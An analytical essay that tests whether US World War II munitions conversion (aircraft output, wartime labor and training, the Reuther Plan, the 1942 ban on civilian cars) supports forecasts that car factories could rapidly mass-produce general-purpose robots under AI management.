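# Wartime Munitions Conversion and the Scaling of General-Purpose Robots: Where the Comparison Fails

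## The wartime precedent behind forecasts of fast robot production

Between July 1940 and August 1945, the United States produced almost 300,000 military aircraft. Car makers and their suppliers did part of that work after stopping civilian production, and other car plants made tanks. Several people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) treat this as a precedent. They expect AI systems to control machines well enough for most physical work, and they argue that car factories could then switch to robots about as fast as they once switched to munitions, or faster. The strength of the precedent depends on what made wartime production so fast and how many of those conditions would exist again.

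### What the aircraft plants achieved

*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, puts the cost of the aircraft program at almost $45 billion, about a quarter of the whole American munitions program. Factories delivered more than 96,000 military planes in 1944, nearly 16 times as many as in 1940. Planes also became larger and more complicated, so the count understates the growth in production. By weight, output rose about 45-fold, from 24.6 million pounds in 1940 to 1,101 million in 1944. On average, it multiplied by roughly 2.6 each year, doubling about every nine months.

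Much of the rise came from adding workers and floor space. Employment grew perhaps sixteenfold and floor space perhaps twelvefold, though subcontracting makes the count inexact. Dividing the growth in weight by the growth in employment implies that output per worker grew a little less than threefold. This roughly matches a separate wartime measurement, in which the average employee's output rose from 1.05 pounds of airframe per working day in July 1941 to 2.70 pounds in July 1944. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 man-hours to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later.

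The official historians credit new production techniques more than any other factor, although arithmetically the extra workers account for more of the growth in output. Both can be true if the techniques let the industry use those workers. In 1939 highly skilled mechanics assembled each plane from the floor up, adjusting parts as they went. The historians doubt that the industry could ever have trained enough people to work that way, but the assembly line let it hire unskilled workers.

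### Conversion, new plants and general-purpose robots

Conversion means switching an existing factory, its tools and its workers from one product to another. The firm keeps its building, its power supply and staff who already know how to run shifts and buy parts. It still has to clear the old line, install and test new equipment, retrain people and find suppliers for parts it has never bought. A firm opening a new plant has no old line to clear, but it has to construct the building before it can install equipment, and it must also train workers and find suppliers.

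How much time conversion saves depends on the country. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that an American car plant can refit for a new product in 6 to 10 months, whereas a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries. Chinese builders can finish a new factory in 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint, so conversion saves little time there. Their example is a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from combustion to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, which is a smaller change than switching from cars to robots would be.

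Wartime production used both converted factories and new ones. Ford's best-known war plant, Willow Run in Michigan, was a new factory for the B-24 bomber. According to *The Production Record*, Ford started production later than most other airframe makers, had many difficulties adapting car methods to airframes, and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought. In 1944 and 1945, the plant became the prime example of aircraft mass production.

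A general-purpose robot is a machine meant to do many kinds of physical work under AI direction. It doesn't have to look like a person, but an arm that only repeats one weld on a car line does not qualify. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a robot workforce made up largely of factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Capable AI would remove that expense. Many forecasters nevertheless count humanoids, and Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025,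 most of them for research or marketing.

### How forecasters use the precedent

In June 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the economics of advanced AI, proposed converting car plants to make robots. Manufacturers were then producing hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, while the car industry made over 60 million vehicles and took in more than two trillion dollars. American industry had made a comparable switch to wartime munitions production over several years, without superhuman management at every step. If the converted plants produced the same mass of machinery as before, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. Shulman also expected AI to coach untrained workers through headsets so that they could do skilled work in the new plants.

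In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd (2025) estimates how many robots the world's car factories could make if they were converted. They produce about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If the factories kept half of that capacity after converting, they could make some 840 million robots a year, at about 80 kilograms each. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it possible in perhaps under five years, because wartime car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years". Todd cautions that the robots have to be good enough to substitute for human workers, and that some component, such as a particular sensor, might run short. If car factories prove unusable, doubling output every year from a start of 10,000 robots would take 17 years to reach a billion.

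The weak point in this calculation is its use of weight. A kilogram of robot contains more motors, gears and sensors than a kilogram of car, so a plant that can press and weld a given tonnage of car bodies may not be able to assemble the same tonnage of robot joints. Shulman allowed that high-end robots are worth somewhat more per kilogram than cars. Todd accounted for the difference only by halving the capacity used in the output figure.

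*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, compares robot production to wartime conversion, when countries switched car factories to making planes and tanks and redirected raw materials and transport to match. It imagines "something similar, except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process", where a superintelligence is an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the scenario, factories in special economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Its account of how such an economy would grow largely agrees with *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, which treats human labor as the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth and expects AI and robots to remove it.

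In an exchange with Todd about the robot estimates, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed how fast production could grow if humans ran the build-up without superintelligence and everyone believed humanoid robots were the key to winning a war. Kokotajlo's figure was roughly tenfold growth a year for a few years, perhaps enough to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years. It came from a brief look at combat aircraft, whose output seemed to have grown tenfold in one or two years early on and then roughly doubled each year. With superintelligence in charge, Kokotajlo guessed that production would reach a billion a year within about a year. Todd replied that tenfold growth a year for five years sounded like a lot, and that wartime production had not quite achieved it. Todd also granted that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war, which could make a robot build-up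 slower.

The aircraft figures support Todd's doubt. At 2.6 times a year, the average growth rate for aircraft weight, going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes about twelve years. Growth was faster at first, but nothing in the record suggests that tenfold annual growth could last for five years. All the American military aircraft of 1944 weighed about as much as six million of Todd's 80-kilogram robots. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would come to roughly twice that weight per year if they were equally heavy, which does not look outlandish beside wartime output. A billion a year would weigh 160 times as much as the 1944 aircraft. The billion figure is based on the size of today's car industry and assumes that its capacity carries over to robots. The war can show that factories are able to change products within a few years, but at wartime growth rates production would not reach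 a billion robots in five years.

The claim about better management has some support in the wartime record. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 at the end of 1943. A study quoted in *The Production Record* calls the time they needed to expand their management "one of the principal factors limiting the speed of the wartime expansion". AI that could plan, schedule and instruct would directly address that limit. Nobody knows how much time it would save, but Todd guesses that a scale-up with superintelligence could be 2 to 10 times faster than any in history. Other wartime delays had little to do with skill. During 1940 and well into 1941, many small firms turned down aircraft subcontracts because ordinary civilian business seemed safer.

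Some forecasters start from evidence other than the war. In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reasons from sidewalk delivery robots and driverless cars, which worked for years without becoming common. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks robots are held back more by poor control than by poor bodies, and so expects faster progress.

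Binder also derives fast growth without the wartime comparison. Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. In the calculation, such an economy doubles its physical output about every year. Starting from today's economy, robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, which is well short of a billion but still very fast. Criticism of the wartime comparison therefore weakens forecasts that rely on it, but not other arguments for rapid growth.

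### Where the inference could break

Written out as steps, the argument from precedent looks like this:

1. American industry multiplied its munitions output within about four years. This much is secure, although growth rates from the first year or two, when output was tiny, are a poor guide to later ones.
2. It managed this largely because existing factories, workers and suppliers switched products. If new plants and new workers mattered more, then the size of today's car industry matters less than how fast a country can build and hire.
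3. Car factories could make robots much as they once made munitions. This fails if robots need parts that nobody yet makes in quantity, or if their designs are still changing when production starts.
4. Factory owners, suppliers and governments would cooperate about as fully as they did in the war. People will still want cars, however, and the prospect of profit would have to do what government orders did then. Denain and Rivière, who find that wartime and similar shocks sped up production growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases, note that demand for capable robots could be far larger than any of those shocks, but also that wartime governments could redirect whole industries.
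5. Superintelligent management would make up for whatever is missing. That is plausible where the shortage is of knowledge or planning, and much less so where it is of legal authority or finished machine tools.
6. Robot output would therefore climb at wartime speed or faster.

A difference between the two cases weakens this argument only if it involves something that made wartime production fast. Some differences favor robot makers. An aircraft plant had to train new workers one at a time, but a robot maker can copy a skill to every machine of the same type once one control program has learned it.

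### Five conditions and four questions

Explanations of the wartime speed usually cite five conditions. Factories could hire large numbers of people and train them for simple tasks. Government stop orders banned the production of civilian goods such as cars, which freed plants and suppliers for war work. Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts repaid a maker's allowable costs and added a fee set in advance, so the maker did not bear overruns. Federal agencies centrally controlled scarce materials and decided whose orders came first. Finally, factories are supposed to have worked from proven designs, meaning products already built, tested and used enough to reveal their main faults.

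Four questions apply to each condition:

- What did it do for wartime production?
- Was it really present, and to what extent?
- Would a robot build-up have it?
- If not, could AI replace it?

Checking whether a supposed wartime condition really existed can strengthen the case for fast robot production. In 1940 the Army's air arm hoped to expand around a few models of proven design. *The Production Record* calls that hope an illusion because combat kept forcing changes, yet output still rose. If robot makers also have to build a product that keeps changing, they will share a handicap with the wartime plants, and the comparison will depend on whether theirs is worse.

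Whether AI could replace a condition depends on how the condition worked. Experienced foremen were useful for what they knew, and an AI system that coaches novices through a headset could supply much of that knowledge. A stop order worked because the government could punish a firm that ignored it. An AI system could draft a better order than any wartime official, but without a government to enforce it, car makers would have no more reason to obey.

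## The workforce then and the workforce robots would need

When the United States began to rearm in 1940, millions of Americans had no regular job, so munitions plants could expand for years before ordinary workers became hard to find. Skilled mechanics, engineers and managers were scarce much earlier. Forecasters of robot production expect AI to supply the knowledge those people had, and robots to supply the manual labor later.

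### Spare workers and scarce skills

The standard estimate of American unemployment in 1940 is 14.6 percent. Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, puts it at 9.6 percent. The difference is 2.8 million people on federal relief projects, such as those of the Works Progress Administration, whom the standard series counts as unemployed. They generally worked 24 to 40 hours a week for pay, so Darby is right that they had jobs. But relief work paid about half the average full-time wage, so most of them would probably have left for a factory job. The higher rate is therefore the better guide to how many workers industry could draw on.

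*The Labor Force in Mobilization* (Long, 1952) reports that unemployment fell from 8.4 million to 0.5 million between April 1940 and April 1945, while the labor force, including the military, grew from 54.8 million to 66.3 million. Population growth explains only 3 million of that increase. The armed forces took in 11.8 million people, slightly more than the labor force gained, and civilian employment rose by 7.6 million, slightly less than unemployment fell. In effect, new entrants made up for the draft and the unemployed filled the added civilian jobs, although individuals did not divide so neatly. Many of the new entrants were women. Their share of the labor force rose from about 26 percent before the war to 35 percent at its peak, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996).

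The total number of workers seldom limited wartime production. According to *Mobilizing Labor*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of war administration, labor shortages never became as critical as shortages of raw materials, machine tools or ships. In December 1941 about 4 million people were still unemployed, most industries had not gone beyond a 40-hour week, and there were fewer women in the labor force than a year earlier. Officials spent much of 1942 arguing over how to manage a labor shortage that had not yet happened. Ordinary industrial workers became really scarce only in 1943, and then only in a few areas. The aircraft industry and its suppliers grew from perhaps 100,000 employees in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943, and *The Production Record* found no serious problem in recruiting them.

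People who already knew the work were harder to find. After Germany invaded France in May 1940, the US Navy told its yards to hire. By June 11, some 80,000 people had come to the Brooklyn Navy Yard, which wanted 2,000 more workers. Few of them were qualified, and according to *The BNY in the Inter-War Era Labor History*, the crowd slowed the hiring. By that fall, employers in many parts of the country were short of skilled metalworkers. *The Labor Force*, a wartime article on recruitment and training, gives a government estimate that by late 1942 war plants would need a workforce that was 32 percent skilled, 44 percent semiskilled and 24 percent unskilled.

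Employers responded by splitting jobs into single operations, as aircraft makers did on the assembly line. A beginner could learn one operation much faster than a mechanic's whole trade, provided that the machines were precise enough to make parts that fitted without adjustment. *The Production Record* calls skilled labor "the great difficulty" because factories still needed skilled workers to supervise the beginners. The Army's air arm arranged draft deferments for key technicians and in 1943 even released soldiers to work in an engine plant. Beginners also kept leaving. In 1942, aircraft firms had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to their workforce, so experienced staff were always training newcomers.

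The United States had enough skilled workers for its peacetime industry, but not for an aircraft workforce 20 times as large. Gropman counts a large and skilled labor force among the advantages that made American output unsurprising. In the late 1930s, American manufacturing workers produced more than twice as much per hour as German or British ones.

### Managers, engineers and the training programs

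The five leading airframe companies, whose workforces grew roughly thirtyfold in five years, could not find managers nearly that fast. The shortage grew worse because companies opened branch plants hundreds or thousands of miles from head office, each needing its own executives, and because the armed forces took in men whose employers needed them more. Managers also had to deal with a growing number of government agencies over contracts, tools and materials. Engineers were so scarce that some left established firms and made huge profits by setting up their own.

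People at the time disagreed about how much management mattered. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the Aircraft Production Board, blamed a lag in aircraft output mainly on poor management. The Army Air Forces blamed a shortage of materials, although at other times they had insisted that companies replace inefficient executives. The two explanations are hard to separate. War Production Board officials complained that aircraft companies ordered aluminum at the wrong time, kept poor track of their stocks and hoarded. A firm that did this could run out of metal, or cause another firm to run out, even when the country had enough. Poor planning therefore caused some of the apparent materials shortage, which is a point in favor of forecasters who expect a lot from AI management.

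The government tried to meet wartime labor needs through training. The Office of Defense Transportation's *Federal Aids to Training* (1942) was a guide to four federal programs. Vocational schools taught production workers, and the Apprentice-Training Service helped employers set up apprenticeships. Engineering, Science and Management War Training offered free college-level courses. The Training Within Industry program taught supervisors to train and manage others.

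The vocational courses grew fast once the country was at war. According to *Answering the Call* (2018), by the Association for Career and Technical Education, they had trained 11,552 women for war work by December 1941. By April 1943, 741,322 women were enrolled. The college-level program taught almost 1.8 million people in six years, according to Giorcelli's *Creating the "American Way" of Business* (2024). Its courses for engineers, physicists and chemists, in subjects such as aircraft design, lasted only three months because the students already had a technical education. Managers studied for 18 months, about as long as the time from Pearl Harbor to the middle of 1943.

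Training Within Industry was the most direct attempt to relieve the shortage of competent supervisors. According to the wartime leaflet *Training Within Industry Program*, its courses took 10 hours each and taught supervisors how to train new workers, improve work processes, and handle people. The program's records show that 11,575 firms applied (Bianchi and Giorcelli 2021, *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*). Only 7 percent received all three courses and 48 percent received none, because money and instructors ran out. Each instructor taught only one course, in one small district.

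Those accidents of staffing gave Bianchi and Giorcelli something close to an experiment, because the firms that received training and the applicants that did not had been similar beforehand, with similar trends in performance. The training lasted only a few days, but trained firms were 6 percent more productive than untrained ones within a year and 27 percent more productive after ten years. Thousands of other firms wanted help that would have improved their output but could not get it because there were too few teachers.

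### Staffing plants for ten million humanoids a year

Denain and Rivière's report for Epoch AI suggests that robot factories would need surprisingly few people. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 number, would take some 40,000 construction workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a humanoid factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics. It has 70,000 square feet of floor space and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that 60 percent of the target is realistic, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot per year, so the figure is at least plausible. At that density, making 10 million robots a year would take around 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building one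 such plant takes about 2,000 people, so building 20 would take about 40,000. A battery plant employs about as many people as it took to build, and a car plant two to three times as many, which gives the range for operators.

Nobody has yet achieved the planned production density. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so the assumed 6,000 is at least 12 times its present output. At RoboFab's highest current output per square foot, making 10 million robots a year would take 1.4 billion square feet. That output will presumably rise as RoboFab fills up, but the estimate depends on how much.

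Staffing is even less certain. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab. At the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet of factory space would need about 786,000 people, more than six times the top of Denain and Rivière's range. They acknowledge that RoboFab's ratio is higher than a car plant's and expect larger factories to need fewer workers per robot. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, their range works out to 8 to 24 hours of factory labor per robot, compared with about 157 at RoboFab's ratio. Getting from 157 hours to 24 would require halving labor per robot almost three times. The labor needed for a B-17 at Boeing's Seattle plant fell by nearly half in one year of mass production, so such a reduction is possible, but it would take time after production starts.

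The estimate also leaves out the people who make the motors, gears and sensors. In December 1943, about 1.3 million of the 2.1 million people in the aircraft industry worked for the main contractors, and suppliers employed about six people for every ten at those contractors. With the same ratio and RoboFab's staffing, making 10 million humanoids a year would require almost 1.3 million people.

Even at RoboFab's ratio, building 10 million robots a year would take nearly 800,000 workers, well below the peak of the American aircraft industry. At that scale, the number of workers does not look like a serious obstacle for a large industrial country. At a billion robots a year, the plants would need 4 to 12 million people by Denain and Rivière's ratios and nearly 80 million by RoboFab's. Anyone who forecasts a billion a year has to assume either factories that need far fewer workers per robot or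 a workforce made up of robots.

Denain and Rivière argue that most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train people while they build the plants. The wartime record supports this for assembly work. There is less support for it in the case of the people who install the line, find out why it keeps stopping and supervise the beginners. Twenty very large plants opening at about the same time would all need such people, and the estimate assumes that human engineers and managers do this work.

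### AI as engineer and manager

AI would be most useful if it could do the work of those engineers and managers. In August 2026, Binder reported that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Binder also compared watching the AI model Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand, and had not managed to automate their own research job. Models have improved since then, but coding suits AI agents unusually well because they can run a program, see it fail and try again within seconds. An agent can draft a factory layout almost as quickly, but nobody knows whether the line will run at the planned speed until the machines are in place. Agents that write most of a laboratory's software can probably also help with machine programs, production schedules and purchase orders. Getting a new plant to work is more like running the store, where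 suppliers and customers do unexpected things.

AI clearly could relieve the shortage of teachers. The wartime program turned away almost half of its applicants because it had too few instructors, and training more took time. A company can run as many copies of an AI tutor as its computers allow, and every copy can teach every course. An AI tutor can also stay with a new worker all day, whereas the wartime program spent 10 hours training the worker's supervisor.

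Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) contains an estimate of how much this could add. In the first stage of its scenario, people still do the physical work, but AI watches through phones or other sensors, gives each worker advice and plans for the whole firm. Forethought multiplies three effects:

- Workers become about twice as productive. The best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
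- Better planning and organization triple the output of firms, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people who have lost office jobs to AI move into physical work.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. It describes the whole analysis as a rough research note.

Tenfold looks too high. Part of a top firm's lead comes from having better workers, so multiplying the first two effects counts some of the gain twice. Top firms may also have better machines and products, which their competitors cannot get from advice alone. Together, the first two effects would make each worker six times as productive. In the airframe industry, which went from building planes by hand to assembly lines, monthly output per employee rose about four and a half times between January 1941 and May 1944, and longer hours explain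 part of that. The 6 percent that firms gained in the year after management training is also far less than a tripling, although constant AI supervision would be a much stronger treatment than a few short courses.

Doubling the number of workers would double output only if the new workers had machines to use. Factories that now run one shift could accommodate some of them by adding a second shift on the same machines. Recruiting displaced office workers would closely parallel the wartime hiring of people who were unemployed in 1940. Like the applicants in Brooklyn, the office workers would arrive without factory skills, but they would have an AI coach.

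Even an AI system that is excellent at planning would depend on workers being willing to follow its plans. In Cotra and Lee, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee considers an extreme case in which an AI model makes all the important decisions in a society and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but doubts that people would put up with it. Coaching in a well-paid factory job is far milder, but even the wartime program included a course on handling people, and firms that took it had fewer strikes.

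### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee's main doubt about AI running industry concerns tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced people have not written down and often cannot fully explain. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks stayed, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each look after something very specific, such as the settings that keep one machine from producing one kind of fault. Lee expects similar situations throughout the economy, so an AI system that had read everything ever published might still not know how to run a factory.

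Cotra replies that automating those jobs would be profitable, so companies will train AI systems on this kind of work by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for good results. Cotra adds that AI systems may become good enough at learning that they don't need such training. They could read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

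Lee questions the profit motive for automation, because replacing a chip plant's staff saves only their salaries if they aren't what limits its output. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more plants, since AI companies want more chips than the existing ones can make. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but suspects that the hard part of building them is transferring expertise that people find difficult to write down. Both now think this knowledge is valuable, but they disagree about whether AI can acquire it. The moderator, Clara Collier, points out that the incentive to automate is weaker for the many obscure products further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the jobs involved in making them as part of a very broad range of physical skills, much as language models learned many kinds of intellectual work at about the same time.

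Lee's thought experiment assumes harsher conditions than a normal robot build-up would face. In a normal build-up, the experts would still be there, and companies could pay them to answer questions or wear cameras while they work. Ford's experience at Willow Run is a closer comparison. The know-how did transfer there, but it took years, even with help from the aircraft makers.

Cotra's second reply depends on how many attempts an AI system would need and how long each one takes. A failed attempt at making a precision gear uses up steel and machine time, and some faults show only after the gear has run for months. AI could learn more from each attempt than a human engineer and share the result with every other plant immediately, but it would still have to wait for those faults to appear.

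Cotra and Lee also disagree widely about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years and gives a median of 50 years. Producing robots with human help is much less demanding, so even if Lee is right, the world could have a great many robots long before AI systems become self-sufficient.

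### Robots that build robots

The largest difference in robots' favor is that finished robots could join the workforce that assembles more of them. Wartime industry could train people quickly, but the bombers it built could not help assemble more bombers.

Suppose 10,000 robots already work well, and each can build one more robot a year, along with its share of the parts, tools and factory space. If all of them build robots, their number doubles every year. If half of them do other work, their number grows by half each year. The table, which leaves out wear, compares these cases with a human workforce that makes 10,000 robots every year.

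| Years from start | People build 10,000 a year | Half of the robots build robots | All of the robots build robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 34,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 76,000 | 320,000 |
| 10 | 110,000 | 577,000 | 10,240,000 |

The third column also applies if all the robots build robots but work half as fast, so a modest difference in how well they work has a large effect after ten years. How long they last matters too, because if they lasted only a year on average, the new robots would just replace the old.

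The loop adds few robots at first. Even the fastest case has only 80,000 after three years. Denain and Rivière, who leave the loop out, think that factories with human staff could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year about three years after a surge in demand. People would therefore build most of the early robots, and the shortage of engineers and skilled workers would matter most in those years.

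The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate that, with today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI to control it, the first doubling would take about a year.

Forethought compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would take about two years to produce as much as those buildings and equipment are worth. Forethought then assumes that AI control would shorten this by a factor of 2 to 4, to a year or less, but that factor is a guess. The calculation also treats all manufacturing output as if it could become new factories, when a good deal of it is food, medicine and other things that people consume.

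The other calculation estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and is twice as productive per hour as the average worker, does the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because the robots would need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. It then shortens the estimate to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. Binder's similar calculation gives six weeks, because it assumes a robot that produces almost the same value per year, about $260,000, but costs only $30,000.

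The time a robot takes to pay for itself is also the time it takes to double the number of robots only if the owner can buy another at the old price. Binder expects prices to rise early in a boom, as investors bid against one another for machinery and construction workers.

Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double about every year avoids this problem because it uses tables of what industries buy from one another. The entry for aluminum, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into producing it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries in such a table can grow together if their output goes back into new capacity. Binder applies this method to American production in 2017. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If half the output went to people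 instead of new capacity, doubling would take 20 months. Making robots and the computer chips that control them ten times as expensive would barely slow growth, because they are such a small part of total output.

These rates describe an economy that already makes mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories. Today's American economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of its investment replaces what has worn out. It has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, the industries that make machines must expand before they can equip other industries. Electricity grows slowly because it is already a large industry and power plants require a lot of capital. It takes about four years to double, but the next doubling takes only two because by then the economy makes far more of the equipment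 that growth requires.

The Forethought and Binder estimates both start when robots already work, so they leave out the time needed to develop the AI and make robot bodies good enough. Forethought assumes that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, and argues that it could also run robots because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. If robots can do only some of the work at first, the yearly doubling will start later and the pace will depend on the human workforce for longer.

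Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because those whom robots replace elsewhere can move to the remaining tasks. Lee objects that these tasks are scattered all over the world. If a product needs ore from a mine in Chile and a robot there can do 99 percent of the job, somebody still has to be at the mine for the last 1 percent. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to fill such gaps, while Lee thinks a whole economy would need far more. The displaced workers would also need the right skills. In June 1940, the Brooklyn Navy Yard had 40 applicants for every job and still could not fill its jobs as quickly as it wanted. With AI coaching, more of those applicants might have qualified, but they would still have had to move to where the work was.

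## Factories freed by the halt in civilian production

American carmakers built their last civilian cars of the war in February 1942. For more than three years afterwards, their plants, engineers and suppliers worked mainly on munitions. Forecasts in which today's car industry converts to making robots assume that similar capacity would be freed, usually without a ban on making cars. People were already disputing the need for a wartime ban in 1940, when a union leader argued that car factories could build planes with their unused capacity.

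### The Reuther Plan

In December 1940, Philip Murray, head of the labor federation that included the United Automobile Workers, sent President Roosevelt a plan for building fighter planes in car factories. Walter Reuther, who directed the union's General Motors department, had written it. *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (1940) contains the plan and the official letters about it. Reuther calculated that the industry could make 8 million cars a year but was making only about 4 million. It ran at 80 to 90 percent of capacity for a few months, and then many plants slowed down or closed. Nash could have built its whole annual output in about 50 working days, and Dodge in 111. Even at the height of the season, Chevrolet's engine plants could have made 123 more engines an hour than the 347 they were making.

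Reuther (1940), in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, argued that carmakers could build as many cars as before and still free much of their machinery for aircraft if they spread production evenly over the year. He wanted them to postpone their next models by six months so that 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics could make aircraft tools and dies instead. A board with three members each from government, management and labor would survey every plant and assign it parts that suited its idle machines. He expected the industry to turn out 500 fighters a day after six months of preparation. He told radio listeners that waiting for new aircraft plants was "snail's pace production in the age of lightning war". Those plants would take at least 18 months, and their owners would fill them with copies of machines that stood idle in Detroit.

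Five hundred planes a day is about 150,000 in a year of 300 working days, more than one and a half times what the whole country delivered in 1944. Fighters are smaller than bombers, but the target still looks far too high for the spare half of one industry's capacity.

Some officials were impressed. Jerome Frank, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, questioned Reuther for several hours with a group of colleagues and urged Roosevelt to meet him soon, because carmakers would start tooling up for new models within weeks. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was organizing defense production, was less enthusiastic. In a reply drafted for Roosevelt to send to Murray, Knudsen pointed to an existing program for four types of bomber, the planes the country most needed, and suggested a meeting.

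In January 1941 Reuther's union compiled a list of the objections that had appeared in the press. Defense officials thought that aluminum was short, that nobody could find enough machine tools within six months, and that car plants already had major defense jobs. Other critics said that a car engine produced about 100 horsepower, while an engine for a combat plane had to produce more than 1,000 and weigh as little as possible. Carmakers' forging hammers struck a 12,000-pound blow, but aircraft engine parts needed 40,000 pounds. *Business Week* estimated that building 500 planes a day would take about a million workers, more than twice as many as the car industry employed.

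The union had a fair answer to the objection that aluminum was scarce. When the aircraft maker Northrop complained in early January that a shortage had forced it to cut production, the government's Defense Commission and the country's main aluminum producer had blamed the company for ordering late. Having implied that there was enough metal, officials could not consistently tell Reuther that there was too little.

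### Which tools carried over

*Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942) is a transcript of Reuther's public debate with C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, on March 31, 1942. (This was not the Charles E. Wilson who later chaired the Aircraft Production Board.) The car companies had stopped making cars by then, and the two men argued about whether the companies could have switched to war production sooner.

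Wilson called the plan a "guns and butter" idea because it would have kept car production going and used only the surplus capacity, which he thought Reuther had overstated. He also objected that the armed services wanted dozens of types of plane, while Reuther had proposed to build one type in enormous numbers. Wilson said very few of General Motors' heavy presses were suitable for making wings and fuselages. Reuther had just gone through a list of the machines in Ford's aircraft-engine plant at River Rouge, and said 85 percent were of kinds that carmakers could convert by retooling.

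Joseph Geschelin, a technical editor at a trade publisher, objected that such counts relied on generic names. Two plants might both own a crankshaft lathe, but a lathe that machined Cadillac crankshafts was the wrong size for aircraft engine crankshafts. Reuther agreed that crankshaft lathes were among the 15 percent that Ford had to buy new, because an aircraft crankshaft needs more room to turn.

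Neither man gave a figure for the industry as a whole. Reuther was an interested party, and his 85 percent covers one engine plant, where the work most resembled car making. It also describes what retooling could achieve, not what companies had done. Wilson was talking about airframes, which Reuther had counted on using the body presses to make. The two claims are compatible because carmakers could reuse many of the lathes, grinders and gear cutters that made engines but few of the presses that made bodies.

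Even if the 85 percent figure were correct, it would be a poor guide to how soon a factory could start production, because that depends on the machines the factory lacks. An engine line, for example, can't run without its crankshaft lathe. The missing machines were scarce in 1941, although Reuther's plan surely needed far fewer of them than a new factory did.

### The ban on civilian cars

The government first let carmakers build both cars and munitions instead of moving production into idle capacity. Car output in the first half of 1941 approached its 1929 level. Officials then ordered cuts, but the companies still tooled up for their 1942 models. Reuther called this retooling the greatest waste of skilled labor in the country's history.

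On January 1, 1942, less than a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Office of Production Management froze sales of new cars. Later that month its successor, the War Production Board, ordered companies to stop making passenger cars, though they could still build military vehicles. The last passenger cars left the lines in February, and officials rationed the roughly half a million finished cars to buyers such as doctors and police forces.

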